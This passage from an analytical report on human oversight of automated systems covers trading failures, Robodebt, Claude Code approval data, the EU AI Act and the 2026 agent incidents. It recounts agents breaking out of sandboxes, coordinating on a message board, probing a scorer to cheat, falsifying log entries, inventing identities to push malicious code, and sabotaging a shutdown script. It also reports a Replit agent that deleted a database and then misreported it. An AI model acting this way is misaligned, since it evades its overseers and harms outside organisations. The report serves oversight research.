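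Speed explains only part of this. Knight's staff had forty-five minutes, much longer than the minute that the Patriot crew had in Iraq. If the losses built up evenly, they came to about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to around $50 million. But Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause first, as most engineers would. Where stopping is safe, it should come first, and the router could have stood idle while they looked for the fault.

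The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only a few stocks, so it remained bound by the rest.

### Price spikes too fast for a person

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for much shorter events in price data with millisecond resolution from 2006 to 2011. They found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in individual US stocks, more than a dozen per trading day. They counted an event only if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within a second and a half. Their study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2013, after a 2012 preprint titled *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*.

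Johnson and colleagues claimed that the market behaves differently below a certain timescale. Crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds were frequent, and their sizes followed a different statistical pattern from those of longer events. They explain this as an "abrupt system-wide transition" from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. People cannot trade that fast, and the machines fast enough to do so have relatively few strategies to choose from, so many of them make the same trade at once. If they are right, this is the closest anyone has come to measuring a threshold beyond which people cannot act.

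Researchers disagree about the explanation. Johnson's team had data on prices but not on who was trading, so it inferred the crowd of similar algorithms from a model. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon examined such crashes in four volatile months and attributed them to market rules, especially a type of order that can sweep through one exchange's offers without waiting for better prices elsewhere. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared several years and concluded that the dominant factor is liquidity, meaning how many orders are waiting to take the other side of a trade. When few orders are waiting, one big order could push a price down ten times in a row without a crowd of algorithms.

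The events seem well established, and nobody can intervene in one that lasts half a second, whatever its cause. The sharp transition is much less well established. The market also kept operating through thousands of these events, so an event that people cannot intervene in is not necessarily a disaster.

### Why five seconds was enough

The five-second halt during the Flash Crash was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem. It worked because it stopped the selling long enough for other buyers' orders to arrive. People exercised control before the halt, when they chose the conditions that would trigger it, and afterward, when they decided which trades to cancel. The halt is therefore closer to Santoro's limits set in advance than to a human on the loop. It did give people at trading firms time to check their data, which they could not do while prices were falling.

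CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, said its safeguards had "operated as designed". The company had an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it.

The two safeguards, a switch to halt trading and the cancellation of trades, were in different markets. The futures exchange had the switch but cancelled nothing, according to Duffy (2010), who testified for CME in the US Senate. The stock exchanges cancelled trades, but trading did not halt across the whole market that afternoon because the existing market-wide circuit breakers never triggered, as the regulators acknowledge in a passage quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. Two weeks after the crash, Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told senators that the agency was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far.

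A circuit breaker needs someone with authority over all the trading, a measurement that can be used to detect trouble, a way to stop that does little harm, and preferably a way to undo what has already happened. Even the stock market meets these conditions only partly. The SEC linked Knight Capital's orders to a price move of more than ten percent in just 37 of the 154 stocks, so a pause triggered by a move of that size would probably not have stopped most of the unwanted trades.

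Outside markets, a company that runs its own agents has the authority to stop them, and can usually do so without much harm. But it has no number to trigger an automatic halt, as a share price can by dropping within seconds where everyone can see it. A wrong figure in an office report may look ordinary. When agents from different companies deal with each other directly, there is also no one with the authority to stop them all, though if they all went through one marketplace, its owner could install a circuit breaker.

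In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and make a market shock worse. It also warned that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The committee presented both as risks, not as events that had already happened. Circuit breakers offer limited protection because they halt trading but leave the models unchanged, so if every firm's model still recommends selling when the market reopens, the pause only delays the fall.

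### Clicking "approve"

The best data on how people supervise AI agents at work comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked for the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

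A high approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless, but the other August figures are more worrying. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of the users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Users did read some requests, however, rejecting 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

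Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate AI check on each action, blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands.

People refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the two checks had been independent, people would have been expected to refuse about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

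Like the volunteers in earlier experiments, the testers had little at stake, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing quite different work.

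On 14 August Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the software goes back to asking the user. Having seen few requests, that user may be less tired than the testers but will know less about what the agent has been doing. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

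### Longer runs, fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step.

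That is plausible, and it amounts to people moving from in the loop to on the loop. How well this works depends on which problems the interruptions catch. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People can see those problems. The interruption rate does not measure how many silent defects they missed, and participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most such defects.

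The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly. Turn length also understates how much there is to review when an agent hands work to subagents, because the agent finishes sooner. In November, Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) described agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act, so run length is not a very useful measure for them.

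The most reassuring finding in the February study is that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million agent actions sampled from Anthropic's business customers appeared irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). If that rate applied to the 155 agents in the earlier calculation, they would take little more than one irreversible action a minute, and three reviewers could check them all. But an AI model labelled the actions, seeing each one in isolation, and almost half the sample was software work, where engineers keep old versions of what they change. Hospitals and payment systems would probably have a higher rate.

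Even when people can undo an action, they have to know that they can. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped a production database against instructions while working for the investor Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. A more trusting user might have given up and lost the data permanently because of a false report. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents experiment on from those that customers rely on, a barrier that does not depend on anyone monitoring the agent.

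Anthropic reports that during a long session, its agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme sent people demands to repay welfare benefits, many of which they had been entitled to. The scheme used no AI, and no part of the process was fast.

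Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a total for the year. When the two did not match and the person sent no further proof, software divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the income for each fortnight. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 every fortnight, so the student appears to have worked while on benefits and to owe money. Both sets of records were accurate, and the error came from combining them, as in the invented strike chain.

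Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand, while the automated scheme sent out up to 20,000 notices a week. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before, and officials often struggled to explain where a figure had come from.

The responsible department had legal advice from 2014 that averaging in this way would need a change in the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The department kept raising them and did not appeal, although an appeal would have brought the question before a higher court. When a recipient named Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government cancelled her debt before the case could be heard. In November 2019 it conceded that the debt of a second claimant, Deanna Amato, was unlawful, and it stopped raising debts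 from averaging alone. It announced refunds the next year. A court later said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

Officials could have turned the software off at any point in those four years, but they chose not to. Recipients and tribunal members understood the fault but could act on only one debt at a time, while the ministers and senior officials who could end the scheme had promised savings from it. A single court case eventually ended it because the ruling on the method applied to everybody. The scheme shows that appeals can fail to correct automated decisions, because an agency can settle each complaint and keep applying the rule to people who don't complain.

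### When switching off does the damage

The Australian budget had come to rely on money from Robodebt, so stopping the scheme was expensive even though the old manual process still existed. Other systems are hard to stop because little remains to replace them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme form of this "irreversible entanglement", and milder forms are already common.

During the 2010 Flash Crash, trading firms' software paused itself. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could follow only some of the shares. The pauses worked as intended, and pausing was the cautious choice for each firm. But when many firms paused together, they removed buyers from the market, which made the crash worse and led to shares in good companies trading at a penny.

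In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet installed it, but people had to repair many of the others by hand. Although CrowdStrike had quickly regained control of the update, the disruption from losing the computers continued, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

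Both episodes were temporary, since the staff who had run things before were still there and the machines were eventually restored. Dependence on AI agents is newer and harder to judge. Anthropic reports in a study of about 400,000 sessions that Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but this doesn't show whether they could still do the work without it. A company could find out cheaply by switching its agents off for a day and seeing what work stops.

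### Europe's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to require by law that people can intervene. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while the systems are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

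These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list includes employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

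Article 14 covers more of the five steps than most rules do, and it is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires developers to make oversight possible but sets no minimum for how often that oversight must succeed. Even if a system had good documentation and a working stop button, its supervisors might catch only one dangerous action in seven, as Anthropic's testers did. The standards could close this gap by requiring the planted-error checks that Reid and colleagues recommend.

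The law would also not have covered most of the failures described here. It excludes military systems, and its list of sensitive uses does not include share trading or ordinary coding agents. The list does include decisions to reclaim welfare benefits, but under the Act, systems that only carry out rules written by people should not count as AI, so a scheme that divides by 26 would probably not be covered. The "safe state" requirement may be the hardest to meet. A developer can make sure its own system halts cleanly, but in May 2010 the safety of halting depended on how many other firms were halting too.

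## The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, several hundred AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out after about two and a half days without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI took another week to discover they were its own. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute soon disclosed incidents too. All the incidents happened in tests of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, so they are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but better evidence of how long people take to notice and what then stops the agents.

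### The test that reached Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found that a shared service for installing software also let them leave notes for each other and reach the internet.

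Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records. They counted about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Hugging Face recovered a log of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, roughly two and a half of them inside its own systems, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026). They occurred every 22 seconds on average, so six people working around the clock could have reviewed them all at two minutes each, but it was harder to know which of tens of thousands of agents to watch.

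### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before they understood what was happening.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled July's outage did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
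| 5 July | An outage, and evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests and, a day later, linked them to Hugging Face |

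The first message on a board dates from 12 May, ten weeks before OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. The alert of 27 June is the clearest missed chance to intervene, because the responders had noticed the activity and correctly identified its source. Intervention failed at the next step, when they decided what to do. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

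The July rebuild erased the message board, but the agents still tended to make one. OpenAI had trained its main research model while the earlier board was in use, and agents built on that model had a new board running by 8 July.

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them while dealing with its own break-in, which is how OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

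### What stopped the agents

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI software that sorts security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents spread through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

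When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

Most of the activity had already died down when Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Nothing in the public record suggests that a person did it to stop the attack. If the coordinators had kept running, the attack would have been much more active when Hugging Face cut the agents off.

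The agents that remained put up little resistance. One assumed the loss of access was a temporary fault and waited. But other agents kept working inside OpenAI and had administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all use of the main model's family by 23 July, then found and stopped another version on 29 July.

Hugging Face could cancel credentials and rebuild servers, but nobody can reliably recall copied data. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and made parts of some private datasets public. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

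One agent obtained a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers. It held back because of what it called, in the investigators' paraphrase, "huge ethical risks," but it went on exploring with stolen credentials. Hugging Face had not yet revoked the key, so the servers were safe at that moment only because the agent chose not to use it.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI (2026) first described the agents as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the new message board, but had no way to make a cheat look legitimate. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any route but the intended one, and agents that had read a paper about ExploitGym expected a scorer to check their records. The agents attacked Hugging Face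 mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The attack gained the agents nothing, because they could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

The evidence for this motive is the reasoning that the models write out as they work, and words such as "expected" describe that text. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer. About 60 were mainly interested in it, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the agents and the investigators did not check its work closely, so the proportions are rough.

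A supervisor guarding the answers would therefore have guarded the wrong thing. With more accurate instructions, the agents might have had much less reason to go outside OpenAI, though they would presumably still have cheated.

### A chain of command that nobody designed

The investigation found that OpenAI had started the agents separately, with no orchestrator over the group, and that the agents then produced an orchestrator themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that many people in July had wondered whether a top-level agent knew about the hacking or its subagents had drifted from its goals.

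One agent with a large computing budget took over an earlier agent's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Many recipients passed parts of their tasks to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a task that traced back to this agent. It also appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to run experiments that would ruin their own chances but help the rest.

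The agents shared discoveries very quickly. One found working credentials and later a way to extract data, after which hundreds joined in. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

Torges fears that armies will lose the protection of having somebody in the chain who will refuse a bad order. In the agent incidents, about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one model, and only a few objected. One declined to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, which the agent proposing it then dropped. But the agents' own approval rules, like some human approvals, could be a formality. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

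No agent alerted a person. The investigators found between three and six that considered doing so, and some wrote that it was not their job or that they had nobody to tell. Developers could easily add a way for agents to report problems, but the transcripts give little reason to expect these agents would have used it, since none looked for one.

### Reading a thousand transcripts

Even after the event, people could not work out what had happened without AI. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI agents analyse this material, often through "large nested trees of sub-agents". The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but they missed important findings and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some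 time.

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators checked samples by hand and saw no deliberate deception, but they could not rule it out. A less closely related model would have been better for at least part of the work.

At least 96 transcripts also contain false entries about what a command did. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, seldom about fooling people. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the monitors use a separate set.

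### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Later in July, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Anthropic's model Claude gained unauthorised access to the live systems of outside organisations. The incidents involved six runs and three versions of the model. The earliest occurred in April, about three months before the review found it.

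Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In one run, Claude published a software package that was available for about an hour and ran on fifteen strangers' computers, which removing the package afterwards could not undo. Claude had noted in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay", but then concluded that the environment was simulated. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with its outside testing partners.

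Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random one percent of its runs, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of picking at least one of the six. A live check for any connection to the outside world would have been much more effective.

### The maintainer who said no

On 4 August the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that agents had taken 17 unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests. According to IST, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 15 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately allowed the agents internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer recognised the attempt and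 refused.

Of all the incidents, this is the best example of a human in the loop working. The maintainer could read the proposed code and had no machine-set deadline. The code would not be added unless a person approved it, so the maintainer did not have to stop anything. The institute found no evidence of harm.

However, an agent can approach many maintainers. If each one refused malicious code 95 percent of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, an agent that tried 50 projects would have about a 92 percent chance of getting its code into at least one.

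### How serious were the incidents?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's first announcement was publicity first and an apology second. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued instead that few people were willing to face what had happened. IST rated the incidents level 2 on its warning scale and thought commentators had been either very alarmist or far too dismissive.

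People regained control in every case, and nobody has reported large-scale, lasting damage. IST found the same three conditions behind all of the incidents: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a way to reach the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI calls its own case an outlier. In preliminary experiments, agents were more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems when OpenAI gave them the software and instructions it uses in its coding product.

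A reduction that large would matter. If each of 10,000 agents had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would succeed. Cutting each agent's chance a hundredfold would lower that to 1 percent. These figures hold only if the agents act independently, but a message board lets each one build on what the others have learned.

The claim that the Hugging Face attack was an outlier is also open to question. Its scale may have been unusual, but agents had worked around barriers to finish tasks in other cases too. The first messages in May came from agents looking for a missing protein file, not from a hacking test. In another case that IST describes, an OpenAI model was told to post its work only in the company's chat but broke out of its sandbox to publish it on a public site. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents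 across all the major AI companies.

Nobody outside OpenAI has investigated the whole affair. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators took no payment, and wrote that no important information was missing except where they had marked it. But the questions did not cover whether the company's safeguards worked or how agents took over part of OpenAI's network. METR has called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

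### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI locked away the main model, delayed some training and cut its test environments off from most of the internet. It also extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to far more of its research. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this behaviour.

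The most important change for human intervention is that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish in time that a serious alert is false. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and they then have another 30 minutes to check the alert. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so under this rule staff should have paused the test, provided somebody had rated the alert serious enough.

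The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour in Hugging Face's log, so they could still do a lot in an hour, but they took nearly 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it alerts do not respond.

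## Indicators that the point is near

OpenAI's new rules set out how its staff should respond to a single alert. A government or an army also needs to know whether many small failures add up to a warning that people are losing the ability to intervene. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control. Detection relied on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little independent checking.

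Researchers have since proposed several sets of indicators. No large-scale loss of control has happened, so nobody can check whether these indicators would warn of one. A more modest test is whether an indicator measures what its designers intended and whether it would have changed in the cases already described.

### Indicators and indications

The US think tank IST borrowed its warning method from military intelligence. During the Cold War, analysts listed the preparations an enemy would make before an attack, such as building up equipment, and watched for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues applied the method to AI in February 2026. In their terms, an indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. For example, resistance to shutdown is an indicator, and Palisade Research produced an indication of it in an experiment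 where OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs.

They chose seven indicators after four closed meetings with companies and researchers, a series of interviews and two crisis exercises:

- Scheming: the system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate.
- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable users, or works with other AI systems to get round human control.
- Deception: it creates false beliefs through false statements or strategic omissions.
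- Self-preservation: it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: it obtains access, data or human help beyond what its operators allowed.
- Goal misgeneralisation: it learns a wrong goal that happened to work in training. One game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right.
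- Model and behaviour drift: it gradually becomes less safe or less truthful after release.

The method keeps speculation apart from evidence, but some of the evidence is weak. One study found security flaws in about 12 percent of AI-written code files, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation. People write insecure code too, so the figure is of little use for judging control without the human rate for comparison.

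### Was summer 2026 really Level 2?

The February report also proposed a warning scale from 0 to 5 but deliberately did not specify which level applied at the time. In August, IST rated that summer's agent incidents at Level 2. The table compares the scale's main criteria with those incidents.

| Level | Main criteria | Did the incidents fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere | No |
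| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations | Partly: the agents were taking tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated or sporadic incidents in production, or several research findings on one indicator | Yes: agents reached real systems |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication | Yes, on the second criterion at least |
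| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms | Debatable |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work and harm occurs at scale; or cascading effects on infrastructure | No: people regained control |

By IST's own written criteria, the incidents should have been rated at least Level 3. IST chose Level 2 because the agents had gone beyond the test environment and all the incidents involved unauthorised resource acquisition. Both reasons are sound, but they show only that the incidents reached at least Level 2. The criteria for Level 3 are joined by "and/or", so two indicators in the same system are enough. IST found two in the Hugging Face case and three in the British case, where an agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. It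 called the British case the most concerning because several indicators converged.

Level 4 is harder to apply because its first line lists four conditions without making clear whether all of them must hold. The British case qualifies if one is enough, since it combined three indicators, but not if all four are necessary, since the maintainer refused the code and the AI Security Institute found no evidence of harm.

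IST has a convincing reply to anyone who would instead argue for a lower rating because every incident began in a test with some safeguards off: the agents acted on real systems. Still, the criteria give some support to any level from 1 to 4, a wide range for a six-step scale. IST could measure this problem with little effort by having several analysts rate the same case descriptions independently and comparing their ratings.

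The scale is also poor at showing change. The February report includes the Replit agent that wiped a database in ordinary use among its indications, and it identifies deception, self-preservation and scheming in that case. The criteria therefore supported Level 2, and arguably Level 3, months before the summer's incidents became public.

The term "sporadic" became harder to defend in September. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their models behaved unexpectedly. Some may prove harmless, and even 30,000 would be a small share of a billion runs. But the scale gives no denominator, so it is unclear whether "infrequent" refers to the number of incidents or to their share of all use.

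### A clean record in a dangerous system

Most of the seven indicators describe misconduct by a model. In the invented strike on a fuel tanker, no system schemes, resists shutdown or seeks extra access. Deception is the closest match, but the software doesn't leave the runner-up label off the page on purpose. An analyst who looked only for the seven indicators would probably rate the whole chain at Level 0, even though the commander signed an order that nobody could properly check.

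Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise that people may gradually hand over decisions, and that at the highest levels AI may act too fast for anyone to contain it. They also warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale. Yet none of their indicators measures how fast a system acts, how much of its work people review or whether its owner could manage without it. In the terms of Stix and colleagues at Apollo, the indicators detect triggers better than they detect the state of vulnerability that makes a trigger disastrous.

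An army could therefore stay at a low level for years while losing the ability to intervene. Conversely, a badly behaved agent with no access to anything important would raise the level without bringing the point of no return any closer.

### A score for control during a mission

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, treats control over military agents as a quantity that rises and falls during a mission. The Control Quality Score uses six measures, each running from 0 for no control to 1 for full control, and takes the lowest:

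score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

The paper's example follows eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. Sahoo invented the scenario and its figures.

| Measure | Start | 23 min | 28 min | 33 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₁: how well the agents' reading of orders matches what the operator meant | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| n₂: how much behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change intended | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
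| n₃: how closely the agents' confidence in key assessments matches the operator's | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| n₄: share left of an allowance for irreversible actions | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| n₅: how recently the operator confirmed the agents' state | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| n₆: share of agents that respond and follow orders | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

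After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target. Three drones accept the data but the operator does not, so their beliefs diverge and the score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. Five minutes later, the commander tells the drones to ignore the target. Two of them comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere, and the score falls to its low of 0.58. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs and blocks the false source. The score rises to 0.71, then to 0.86 after a scheduled check at 45 minutes.

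Each range of the score triggers a response:

- Above 0.8, the mission continues normally.
- From 0.6 to 0.8, the commander checks on the agents more often.
- From 0.4 to 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions.
- From 0.2 to 0.4, a person must authorise each action.
- Below 0.2, the agents carry out a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base.

Software outside the agents enforces the tighter restrictions, so an agent cannot reason its way past them.

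Taking the lowest measure is a good choice, because an average would have obscured a serious failure in one measure when the other five were healthy. The average of the six was 0.87 when the false data arrived, which would have counted as normal, and 0.78 at the low point.

Nobody has tested the cut-offs, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration. The example's arithmetic is also inconsistent. At 28 minutes the paper divides the measured correction of 0.4 by a target of 0.6, which gives 0.67, but it does not divide the readings of 0.92 at the start and 0.88 at 33 minutes. Without that division, the low point would be 0.40, on the border of the level at which a person must authorise every action. Since one drone in eight was not following its orders, the last measure should also have fallen to 0.875.

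### Spending the allowance and sharing a mistake

The allowance for irreversible actions is a bigger problem. Each drone starts with 5 units, and each action uses between 0 and 1, depending on how hard it is to undo. At 33 minutes the score was 0.71 only because of the units already used. Every other measure was 0.82 or higher, and the drones had not become any harder to control.

The recovery to 0.86 requires a remaining allowance of at least 0.86, and used units do not return by themselves. Commanders in the paper can top up the allowance, but no top-up is mentioned in the example. If one drone had used 1.45 of its 5 units, its commander would have had to raise the total to more than 10.

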